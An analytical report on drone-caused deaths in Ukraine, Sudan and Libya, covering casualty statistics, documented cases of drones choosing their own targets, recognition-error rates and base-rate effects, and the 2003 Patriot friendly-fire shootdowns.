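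Counts of drone deaths omit some deaths that drones cause indirectly. For example, someone having a heart attack may die because drone attacks keep an ambulance from reaching them. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces reportedly made 29 drone strikes on electricity facilities and fuel stations across 11 states in just over two weeks from 20 October 2026. Nobody has counted the resulting deaths, but allAfrica reported that Li Fung, who heads OHCHR's team for the country, said the power cuts put dialysis and surgery at risk and pushed people towards unsafe water, which spreads cholera.

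### Kherson, where the pilot could see the victim

Up to April 2025, short-range drones killed 179 civilians and injured 1,481 in Ukraine's Kherson region, more than half of all civilian casualties from such drones in the country. The Dnipro River is the front line there, and Russian pilots operate from the far bank.

In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, a separate body from the monitoring mission, concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity with drones in the region. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine destroys Russian drone unit after Kherson infant killed* summarises the findings. The attacks began in July 2024 and killed nearly 150 civilians in Kherson city and 16 other places. The commission found that they were deliberate, widespread and systematic, and part of a coordinated state policy to terrorise people into leaving.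 It inferred the policy from how often the attacks recurred, the videos that circulated afterwards, and many posts that openly urged residents to go.

In its bulletin, published a month later, the mission more cautiously called the pattern "consistent with a policy of systematic targeting" of any person or vehicle in certain areas. Russian-language social media channels had declared parts of the region a "red zone" in which any moving car was a target, but the mission could not establish who ran those channels or whether they spoke for the army. It was more certain that pilots in individual attacks had at least failed to check their targets, and it found that some appeared to have attacked civilians on purpose, which is a war crime.

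Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians. Some attacks may have been mistakes, because soldiers on both sides of the river have used ordinary cars, and the mission saw footage of uniformed men in unmarked vehicles. Some pilots may also have assumed that any man near the front was a soldier. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region. The law requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and hold fire.

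Mistaken identity does not explain the attacks on marked ambulances, and it is a poor explanation for an attack in Antonivka in October 2024. A 68-year-old man stopped his car when he noticed a drone behind it. He got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age, and raised his hands to show that he was unarmed. The pilot dropped an explosive on him, and he survived with injuries.

Ukrainian drones have also killed civilians. The mission attributed 61 deaths in occupied territory up to April 2025 to short-range drones, and it recorded at least six strikes on ambulances there. There is less evidence about how those pilots chose their targets, because Ukraine had not published comparable footage and the mission could not visit the territory.

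These attacks count against a common argument for precise weapons, that a better view of the target protects bystanders. A pilot could use the camera to spare a cyclist or a woman at a bus stop, but a pilot who wanted to kill that person had a far better chance of doing so with it. The mission judged that improvements in targeting had made the drones more precise without giving civilians more protection.

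### Soldiers

No independent body verifies which weapons killed soldiers, as the UN does for civilians, and both armies disclose little about their losses. Most estimates come from people involved in the war. Roman Kostenko, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides, and commanders put the share as high as 80 per cent in some battles.

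Ukraine makes drones on a huge scale and asks its allies to help pay for them, so politicians such as Kostenko have a reason to stress how well they work. The figure may also be too high because drones film their own attacks, whereas a shell fired into a wood at night may leave no record of who fired it or whether it hit anyone. The estimates also combine the dead with the wounded, so drones' share of deaths alone could be higher or lower.

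Even if the true share were half as large, drones would be killing many more soldiers than civilians in Ukraine, because military losses are far greater. We cannot tell from this share how many soldiers would be alive without drones, because artillery was killing soldiers in great numbers before drones were.

### Do drones add deaths or replace shells?

The same objection applies to civilian deaths. An army that sends a drone into a village might otherwise have shelled it, and the shelling might have killed as many people or more. If so, the number of deaths attributed to drones rises while the total number of deaths stays the same or falls.

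In 2025, short-range drones killed 354 more civilians in Ukraine than in 2024, and all other weapons killed 72 more. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, deaths from short-range drones rose by 200 and other deaths by 74. On this arithmetic, short-range drones account for 83 per cent of the first increase and 73 per cent of the second. If drones had only replaced other weapons, deaths from those weapons should have fallen, but they rose in both periods.

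The monitoring mission said in *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that long-range attacks had largely driven the rise in civilian deaths and injuries. Short-range drones account for about 45 per cent of that combined increase.

But "everything else" is a crude category because it includes missiles that hit Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres from the front, which short-range drones could not have replaced. The monthly reports, including OHCHR's updates for December 2025 and June 2026, show in more detail which weapons killed whom.

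| Month | Short-range drones | Long-range weapons | Aerial bombs | Artillery, mines and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 58 | 34 | 21 | 44 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 126 | 44 | 34 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 183 | 105 | 38 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 177 | 92 | 35 |

Artillery and rocket fire killed 43 civilians in Ukraine in December and 27 in June, while deaths from short-range drones rose from 58 to 89. This is roughly what we would expect if drones had replaced some artillery and rocket attacks and also killed people whom those attacks would have missed. The figures are far from proof, because they cover only two months and casualties in Ukraine usually rise through spring and summer (UN News, 2026).

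Short-range drones' share of the increase also depends on which months are compared. From December to October, monthly deaths rose by 215. Short-range drones account for only 10 of those, and missiles, long-range drones and bombs for nearly all the rest. On 2 November, bombs hit a school site in Komyshuvakha where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). That attack alone may have killed more people than short-range drones did in all of October.

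The early part of the war in Ukraine is the best evidence that armies can kill very large numbers of civilians without these drones. OHCHR had verified 8,490 deaths by April 2023, more than half of the 16,431 it had verified by the end of June 2026. Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, reported at the time that heavy artillery, rockets, missiles and air strikes caused most of the early casualties. Where armies fight, and whether they bombard cities still full of people, can affect the number of civilian deaths more than whether they use new weapons.

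The figures for Sudan are even less conclusive. Drone deaths fell from about 185 a month in the first half of 2026 to about 130 a month from July to October, while deaths from other causes rose from about 47 to 80 a month. Other weapons may have replaced drones, but the front lines also moved, and the counts for the latest months are the least complete.

The rise in Ukraine's total shows that the war has become more dangerous for civilians and that drones are a growing part of the danger. It doesn't show how many people would have lived if nobody had built the drones, because we can't observe the same war without them. An army without drones might have fired more shells into the same villages.

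To judge whether drones added deaths or replaced shelling, the way individual people died is better evidence than the totals. Artillery could already reach much of the strip near the front, but a gunner firing at a map reference does not follow one cyclist down a street. Many of the people whom drone pilots hunted in Kherson were alone or in a single car, away from any apparent military target, and a shell would have hit them only by chance. Drones probably added a substantial number of deaths there and replaced some shelling elsewhere, but nobody has a sound way to estimate either effect.

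### Who chose the target

Nearly all the short-range drones in these records are remotely operated, though a few follow a route set in advance and carry no camera. Long-range attack drones are mostly pre-programmed, so people chose their targets too. The UN sorts deaths by type of weapon, not type of guidance, so its counts could include deaths caused by some drones whose software steered the final approach, or by a few that picked their own targets. Very few cases of drones picking their own targets are documented, and the clearest is the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026.

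Russian drones have begun to scatter anti-personnel mines in populated areas, and one of these mines killed three civilians in a yard in Kharkiv region in March 2025. Under the ICRC's broad definition, the mine was an autonomous weapon, although a remotely operated drone delivered it.

Target-recognition software contributed little to the other deaths. The drones became deadly because they were cheap, plentiful and equipped with good cameras, and because some operators chose to attack civilians or did not bother to check their targets. A ban that covered only autonomous weapons would leave all of these drones in service.

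## Drones that choose their own targets: how they work and whom they have killed

The clearest case of a drone choosing its own target and killing people occurred on 6 July 2026, when three civilians died at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The evidence for earlier cases in Ukraine and Libya is much weaker. Known cases account for a tiny share of all drone deaths, but some victims have probably gone unrecognised because it is hard to establish who or what aimed a drone after it has exploded.

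### From launch to impact

Before a drone that chooses its own targets takes off, people choose the area, plan a route and load pictures of the ground along it. They also install a recognition model trained to find certain classes of object, such as trucks or fuel tanks.

After launch, the drone has to stay on course without outside help, often while the enemy is jamming satellite signals. The onboard computer uses motion sensors to estimate how far the drone has flown, but small errors add up, so it corrects the estimate by matching the camera's view to stored pictures. Russia's V2U attack drone probably does this with images on a 128-gigabyte drive, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U also has a downward-facing laser that measures its height, which may let the computer match the rise and fall of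 the ground against a stored map.

When the drone is over the search area, the software picks an object whose recognition score passes the threshold. If several objects pass, it needs a further rule, such as choosing the one with the highest score. It then steers the drone into the chosen object.

Terminal guidance also does that final steering, but a person chooses the target. Russia's Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, exists in both forms. The ordinary version has a pilot and uses terminal guidance software for the last stretch. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that this software follows a moving patch of high contrast and does not classify it as a tank or anything else. It doesn't need to, because the pilot has already identified the target. The newer version has no pilot, so its software must classify objects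 as well as follow them. If it classifies an object wrongly, the drone can accurately hit something no person would have chosen, whereas an error in following makes a drone miss the target a person chose.

Who is at risk depends largely on what kind of object a drone targets. Dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* mentions an autonomous interceptor, presented by the Ukrainian company Fourth Law, that attacks other drones. It poses little danger to people on the ground except from falling debris. Drones that hunt for people, or for fuel tanks in a city, are far more dangerous.

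### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia had been testing autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, according to Ukraine. On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov wrote that Russian forces had begun using them there in large numbers (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026). Beskrestnov, an electronics expert known as Flash or Flesh, had published the photographs of the Shahed's Nvidia module a year earlier and now advises Ukraine's defence minister. He warned that the detectors people carry to pick up a drone's radio signal would no longer save them.

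Three days later, Russia launched drones at the city in waves. The news site Meduza reports that one group of about six flew without any radio transmissions. Operators had programmed one of these drones to fly to a particular petrol station. On the final approach, its software was supposed to pick the exact target, probably the station's propane tanks, which developers had reportedly trained it to recognise.

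The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* describes it crashing into a wall and exploding. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

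All of this comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, whose findings Kramer reported in *The New York Times* in August. Russia had not publicly acknowledged the strike when Gizmodo covered it later that month.

People put these three victims in danger by choosing to attack a petrol station in a city and training the software to look for containers of explosive gas. The software picked an object at the station and steered the drone toward it, but steered poorly. If the Ukrainian account is right, none of the victims was the target. A drone that followed coordinates to the same station might have killed the same people. A pilot would probably have seen the wall, but one who got past it and hit the propane could have killed many more.

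This makes the strike a better example of what autonomous weapons let an attacker do than of the most common fear about them, that software will mistake a civilian for a soldier. Ukraine could not have stopped this drone by jamming a pilot's signal, because there was no pilot.

### What investigators can learn from wreckage

The investigators had to combine several clues because no single part of the wreckage proves that a drone chose its own target. Each clue rules out a different explanation.

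The Molniyas that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for communicating with an operator and were radio-silent in flight, so no pilot was steering them by radio. They could still have been pre-programmed. Radio silence is also consistent with control through a fibre-optic cable, though according to Beskrestnov, Russia was still only testing a fibre-optic Molniya that July.

The drones also carried cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, so they could run vision software. But Russia has used the same module in a Shahed that had a radio link, and The Insider notes that Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. A camera and a computer may serve only for navigation. The terrain pictures stored on the module are equally consistent with that use, since a pre-programmed drone could use them to reach its coordinates.

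The decisive clue is the code, which Ukrainian experts could read because nobody had encrypted the computer. They said it showed which kinds of objects the software had to recognise and attack. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need that information. The drone also had no antenna, so no one could have approved a target that the software found.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Outsiders have confirmed the hardware. *New York Times* reporters photographed the modules in the wreckage of two of the AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia identified the modules from the photographs.

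It is also unclear which drone the readable computer came from. Ukrainian officials said it was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but The Insider says the modules were found in the wreckage of other drones, and Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. That drone exploded, while some others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If the code came from one of those, the experts inferred how the fatal drone worked from another of the same type, which is reasonable but less direct than examining the fatal drone itself.

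The evidence Meduza lists includes no flight log or recording from the drone's camera, so it is difficult to rule out that the drone hit the wall while still following its route, before its software had picked out a tank. In that case, the three were killed by a weapon that could choose its own target but had not yet done so. The investigators may know more than they have made public. Even with these gaps, no other case combines identified victims, recovered parts and readable software.

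### The V2U

A year before the strike, the V2U was the leading candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence described its key feature as the "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Russia first used the drone, which carries a warhead of about three kilograms, in combat in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

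That month, he reported, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv region. He said they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle in the air, and dived. Different colours on their wings apparently let the drones identify one another by camera, so they could keep formation without radio. CSIS adds that the drones had departed from a planned mission, and treats the attack as evidence that they chose their targets without an operator.

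But a person could still fly the V2U at that time. Ukrainian military intelligence found that it had a mobile-internet connection, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, through which an operator could steer by camera. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had no means of outside communication. This is good evidence that the later drones attacked without human approval. The Velykyi Burluk attack happened months earlier, so an operator might have chosen the market.

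If software did choose the van, Long War Journal points to at least two possible reasons. The model may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often drive them. The wreckage can't show whether the strike was an error or the result of a human policy.

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Its account does not name any victims or give a death toll, and "casualties" may refer only to injuries.

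### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones before Russia did. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten small four-rotor drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets.

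The drones sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area to check the result, which was reported as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for this account. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will, because officially Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The government prohibits AI from carrying out the final stage of an attack on people, and Kokhanovskyy says such restrictions stopped the project from going further. He has a commercial reason to describe his technology as deadly. He had another reason that summer, because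 officials at the same event said the government was discussing with companies whether to loosen the rules.

Even if the test happened as he described, it is an inference that these drones killed anyone. A pilot who flies over a heavily contested part of the front after an attack can see bodies and a burnt truck, but unless someone filmed the same ground shortly before, it is hard to know whether these drones, a piloted drone or a shell hit them.

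Reports from 2023 also describe Ukrainian drones that found and attacked targets by themselves. According to dev.ua, they attacked vehicles and not infantry, though a military vehicle near the front usually has someone in it. Ukraine has more recently tested self-targeting drones in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The oldest well-known case, which is also the weakest, comes from Libya. In March 2020, forces of the country's UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. The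 Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a quadcopter that carries an explosive.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) quotes the panel as saying that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Many readers took this as the first report of a robot killing a person. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* is a typical headline.

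The panel's wording supports a much weaker claim. The panel did not state that an autonomous attack had killed anyone, and its "or" leaves open which weapon made which attack. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one that day, and the American broadcaster KPBS (2021) notes that the Kargu-2 also has a manual mode. Aviation Week found that a footnote attributes the information to a single confidential source.

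Remains of a Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, but they show only that someone used the drone there. Turkey disputes the rest of the UN panel's account. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, the Turkish defence procurement chief, as saying that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and that an attack of this kind was impossible. Demir had an obvious interest in denying it, but the panel published little evidence that could prove him wrong.

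### Ranking the cases, and the argument over which was first

The four cases rank as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Case | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Strong: no antennas, recovered modules, target list in the code | Strong: three named victims |
| V2U, 2025 | Fairly strong for drones from late 2025, weak for Velykyi Burluk | Weak: casualties, but no names or number of dead |
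| Bakhmut test, about mid-2024 | One named supplier | Weak: a later view from the air |
| Kargu-2, March 2020 | One confidential source | None |

The V2U ranks above the Bakhmut test because Ukrainian specialists have taken several of the drones apart. On deaths alone, the Bakhmut test could rank higher, because Kokhanovskyy at least made a specific claim.

Commentators have called both the Zaporizhzhia strike and the Bakhmut test firsts, often with qualifications that are easy to miss. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, The Insider reports. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) refers to the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions can be true even if Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers in 2024. Small Wars Journal considers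 the Bakhmut test, if confirmed, the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is true only if one excludes Libya, where the panel never said that anyone died.

This stems from the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, including whether landmines count. After the Libyan report, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) argued in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that these questions would not get easier and that it was time to settle them. Ukraine has no official definition either. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", so a Ukrainian report of an autonomous drone may describe an ordinary one with some automatic navigation.

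Even the Zaporizhzhia drone, which killed three people, may not count as autonomous under every definition. It meets the ICRC's definition because it was supposed to attack when it detected something that matched a general description of a propane tank. Under the American directive, however, a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous.

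### How many deaths are missing from the count

Only the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia have enough evidence to count as confirmed, and even in that case the evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from one side's experts. The three deaths were less than 1% of the 437 civilian deaths the UN recorded in Ukraine that month, and roughly one in 5,600 of those it had verified since the full-scale invasion began.

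No better-documented case seems to have followed the July strike. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026) still used that strike to explain autonomous weapons on 24 October. This is weak evidence that no similar strike happened in between, because investigators took seven weeks to make even the July case public.

The true number is probably higher, because a drone that works as intended destroys most of the evidence, and investigators are left disproportionately with those that failed. Russia has also made the surviving drones harder to examine. In early July, Ukrainian crews shot down an AI-equipped Molniya for the first time, using interceptor drones. The Molniya carried a second detonation circuit that fires when someone opens the top cover, as Beskrestnov explained in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

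Someone watching from the ground has even less evidence. The autonomous Molniya has much the same airframe as the ordinary one, and Russia launches up to ten Molniyas a day towards Zaporizhzhia alone. Radio silence could suggest that a drone is autonomous, but detecting it requires a receiver, and fibre-optic drones are silent too. Investigators who find plywood and a crater will usually record a drone attack, with no means of determining whether the drone chose its own target. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may also leave the attacker with no video feed or operator's log, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny.

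The largest gap in the record is soldiers' deaths, because nobody investigates them one by one. If Beskrestnov's estimate for May 2025 was right, Russia was launching 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month, and at least one of them very likely killed someone. Nobody outside the Russian army knows how many had a pilot at the time.

Observers can also mistake a human-piloted drone for an autonomous one. Reports credited Russia's Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, with using AI to hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. Such mistakes would inflate the count, and armies and manufacturers that want to look advanced have little reason to correct them.

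Autonomous drones would have to have caused a very large number of unrecognised deaths to change the comparison with piloted drones. Even a hundred times the confirmed death toll would be 300. Short-range drones, nearly all of them piloted, killed 580 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 alone.

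## Recognition errors, and whether machines could kill fewer bystanders

Too few killings by autonomous drones have been confirmed to calculate how often the drones hit the wrong target. Better evidence comes from tests of recognition software and from the record of Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Both show serious errors. But people also misidentify targets, and some scholars argue that machines will eventually do so less often. Whether autonomous weapons would spare bystanders depends on their error rate, where armies use them, and how many more attacks they make possible.

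### How recognition goes wrong

The main danger to bystanders is software that labels something harmless as a target. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) describes a test of several models on images with nobody in them. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, GLIP marked about 21 non-existent people per image, while OWLv2 marked none. Adapting the models to the task cut false detections by factors of between 3 and 17 for three of them, including GLIP, but OWLv2 then began to mark a few. That threshold is low, and the test did not involve weapons, but the models differed so much that a general claim that AI can or can't recognise people means little.

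Errors become more common when conditions differ from those in training, a difference known as distribution shift. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) measured how well freely available models trained on civilian pictures detect and recognise objects in military ones in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The team, drawn from European research institutes and arms companies, used 3,316 video frames of people, tanks, armoured vehicles, cars and vans from sites in France and Norway. Their main score, average precision, combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect model would score 100 per cent.

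The best score on pictures taken from the air was 27.1 per cent, by a model that had scored 17.5 per cent before the team retrained it on drone footage of Chinese cities. But the retraining also lowered its score on pictures taken from the ground, from 26.9 to 18.9 per cent, so retraining a model for one setting can make it worse in another. On objects seen from the air that covered less than about 32 by 32 pixels, no model reached 10 per cent on a stricter version of the score.

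Weapons in service probably do better than this, because an army would train its models on military images, as Liezenga and colleagues recommend. Some of the low scores also came from harmless faults, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. But the test was easier than war in one respect, because it put tanks and vans in a single "vehicle" class. A model could get full marks for finding a van without distinguishing it from a tank.

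Suitable military images are hard to get. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* that one existing set of drone images of military scenes does not cover night-time or thermal imaging. If developers train a model only on that set and an army uses it at night, nobody knows what its error rate will be.

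An enemy will also cause errors on purpose. A decoy needs only the features that the model associates with a target, and these may be fewer than a person would check. People fall for decoys too, as NATO pilots did when Serbian forces put out dummy tanks in 1999. A decoy usually just wastes a weapon, but one placed next to a house draws the explosion there. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones may do more harm, because it gives the other side a reason to target civilian vehicles, as may have happened with the V2U.

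Finally, every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose each of 100 pilots has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier. If each pilot meets one such ambulance, they will attack about two in total. Now suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a recognition model has this flaw, and an army loads the model onto 100 drones that each meet one such ambulance. The average is still two, but the actual number attacked will be either 0 or 100. The army can correct all the drones with one update, which it can't do with pilots. How many people die before then depends on how soon somebody notices the flaw, which is harder if the drones have no data link to send back a record of their attacks.

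### Surrender, wounds and civilian status

A tank looks much the same whatever its crew intends, but a person's legal protection from attack depends on their actions and condition. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and civilians lose it only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that recognising these things is easier than it sounds. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that the law relies mostly on visible behaviour. A soldier surrenders only when he raises his hands or waves a white flag, so no one has to infer his intentions. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that some autonomous systems can already recognise such gestures.

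This is a good answer to the claim that only a human could recognise surrender, but it is less reassuring about cheap drones. Raised hands on a distant figure may cover only a few pixels, and the models in the European test did worst on small objects seen from the air. The view improves as the drone dives, but by then the soldier has a second or two before it hits.

Recognising wounded soldiers is a harder problem. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and see that a man has dropped his rifle, while a pilot overhead often cannot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it holds the pilot to a lower standard. That may well be right as law, but it does not address how many people die, because an army could replace infantry with drones and kill more wounded men without breaking any rule.

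Heller accepts that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Villages near a front line are full of similar cases, including farmers carrying tools and men digging. A person can also misjudge these cases, but can wait or ask someone who knows the village. Recognition is also not always what fails. The pilot who attacked a grey-haired man with his hands up in Antonivka apparently had a clear view of him.

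### Why the same weapon can be accurate in one place and lethal in another

In a hypothetical example, a drone's software detects 95 per cent of real targets and has a false positive rate of 2 per cent, meaning that it wrongly labels 2 per cent of everything else as a target. An army uses the drone first over a town, where 10 of 1,000 objects are real targets, and then over a trench line, where 500 of 1,000 are.

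| | Town | Trench line |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets among 1,000 objects | 10 | 500 |
| Correct selections | 9.5 | 475 |
| Wrong selections | 19.8 | 10 |
| Share of selections that are right | 32% | 98% |
| Share of all objects labelled correctly | 98% | 96.5% |

The software is identical in both places. What differs is the base rate, the share of objects in view that really are targets. The general formula is

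share of selections that are right = d × r / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and r the base rate. In the town, d × r is 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095, and f × (1 − r) is 0.02 × 0.99, or 0.0198. Dividing 0.0095 by the sum of the two gives about 0.32. So about a third of the selections are right, and the other two-thirds are civilians or their property. With these rates, wrong selections outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about one object in 49 is a target.

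The last row of the table shows why advertised accuracy can mislead. The software labels 98 per cent of all objects correctly over the town, a higher share than over the trenches, because nearly everything in a town is harmless and the software usually labels harmless objects correctly. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the objects the weapon attacks there are harmless.

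Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, traced the sources of two recognition figures that Heller had used in an earlier article. One was a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. The other, "nearly 95%" certainty in detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure measures what share of target selections would be wrong in a war.

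Some researchers do report that share, which is called the false discovery rate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that spots drones in heat images, defines it as false detections divided by all detections. In the example above, the false discovery rate is 68 per cent in the town and 2 per cent at the trench line. To lower it to 10 per cent in the town, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

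Real attacks are more complicated than the example. A drone with one warhead might attack only the object with the highest score, which could raise its chance of being right. But the false positive rate would probably also be higher in the town, which has more things that look like trucks and armed men than a muddy field does. Commanders can raise the base rate by confining the drone to a small area for a short time, which is one reason for the limits the ICRC wants. They also need to know roughly how many civilians are there, and in a village near a moving front they may not.

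*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is therefore right that the law should cover how an army uses a weapon as well as the weapon itself. Its example is an anti-tank weapon that may attack civilian construction vehicles, a serious problem at a building site but a minor one in an empty field. But this also undermines any general assurance that a weapon is safe, because a test on a range full of tanks cannot show that the weapon is fit for use in a town.

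### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-studied failure of an automated weapon involved the US Army's Patriot missile system during the invasion of Iraq. The Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered an electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They sent the identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both airmen, whom MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names as Kevin Main and David Williams.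 Early the next month, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

Several faults contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the jet's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second type of identification signal, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet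 as its flight path changed.

The crew had followed their rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found no negligence and concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense". *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem. The Army did not fully fix it or tell crews about it in training, and Patriot's organisational culture encouraged them to trust the system without question.

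Such an accident was much more likely because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. American Patriot crews mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18 per cent of the crews' 11 engagements. The rate per sortie is rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot and others came into view repeatedly. Still, when a weapon scans thousands of harmless objects for every real target, even a low error rate per object can mean that a large share of its attacks are mistakes.

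Critics of autonomous weapons often cite these deaths, but the Tornado's case doesn't fit the usual definition of such a weapon, because a human crew launched the missile after the software misidentified the jet. (The British inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous" because it was working without direct links to its headquarters.) Human approval offered little protection because the crew had a minute to decide, poor information, and training that encouraged automation bias. The Defense Science Board nevertheless recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better links between air-defence systems. More operator control makes sense if operators also get the information they need to overrule the software.

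In a similar accident on 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, without killing anyone. A few days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most observers suspected a Patriot, while anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. The cause was still unsettled at that point, so the report is poor evidence of a software error.

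### Interceptors that protect cities

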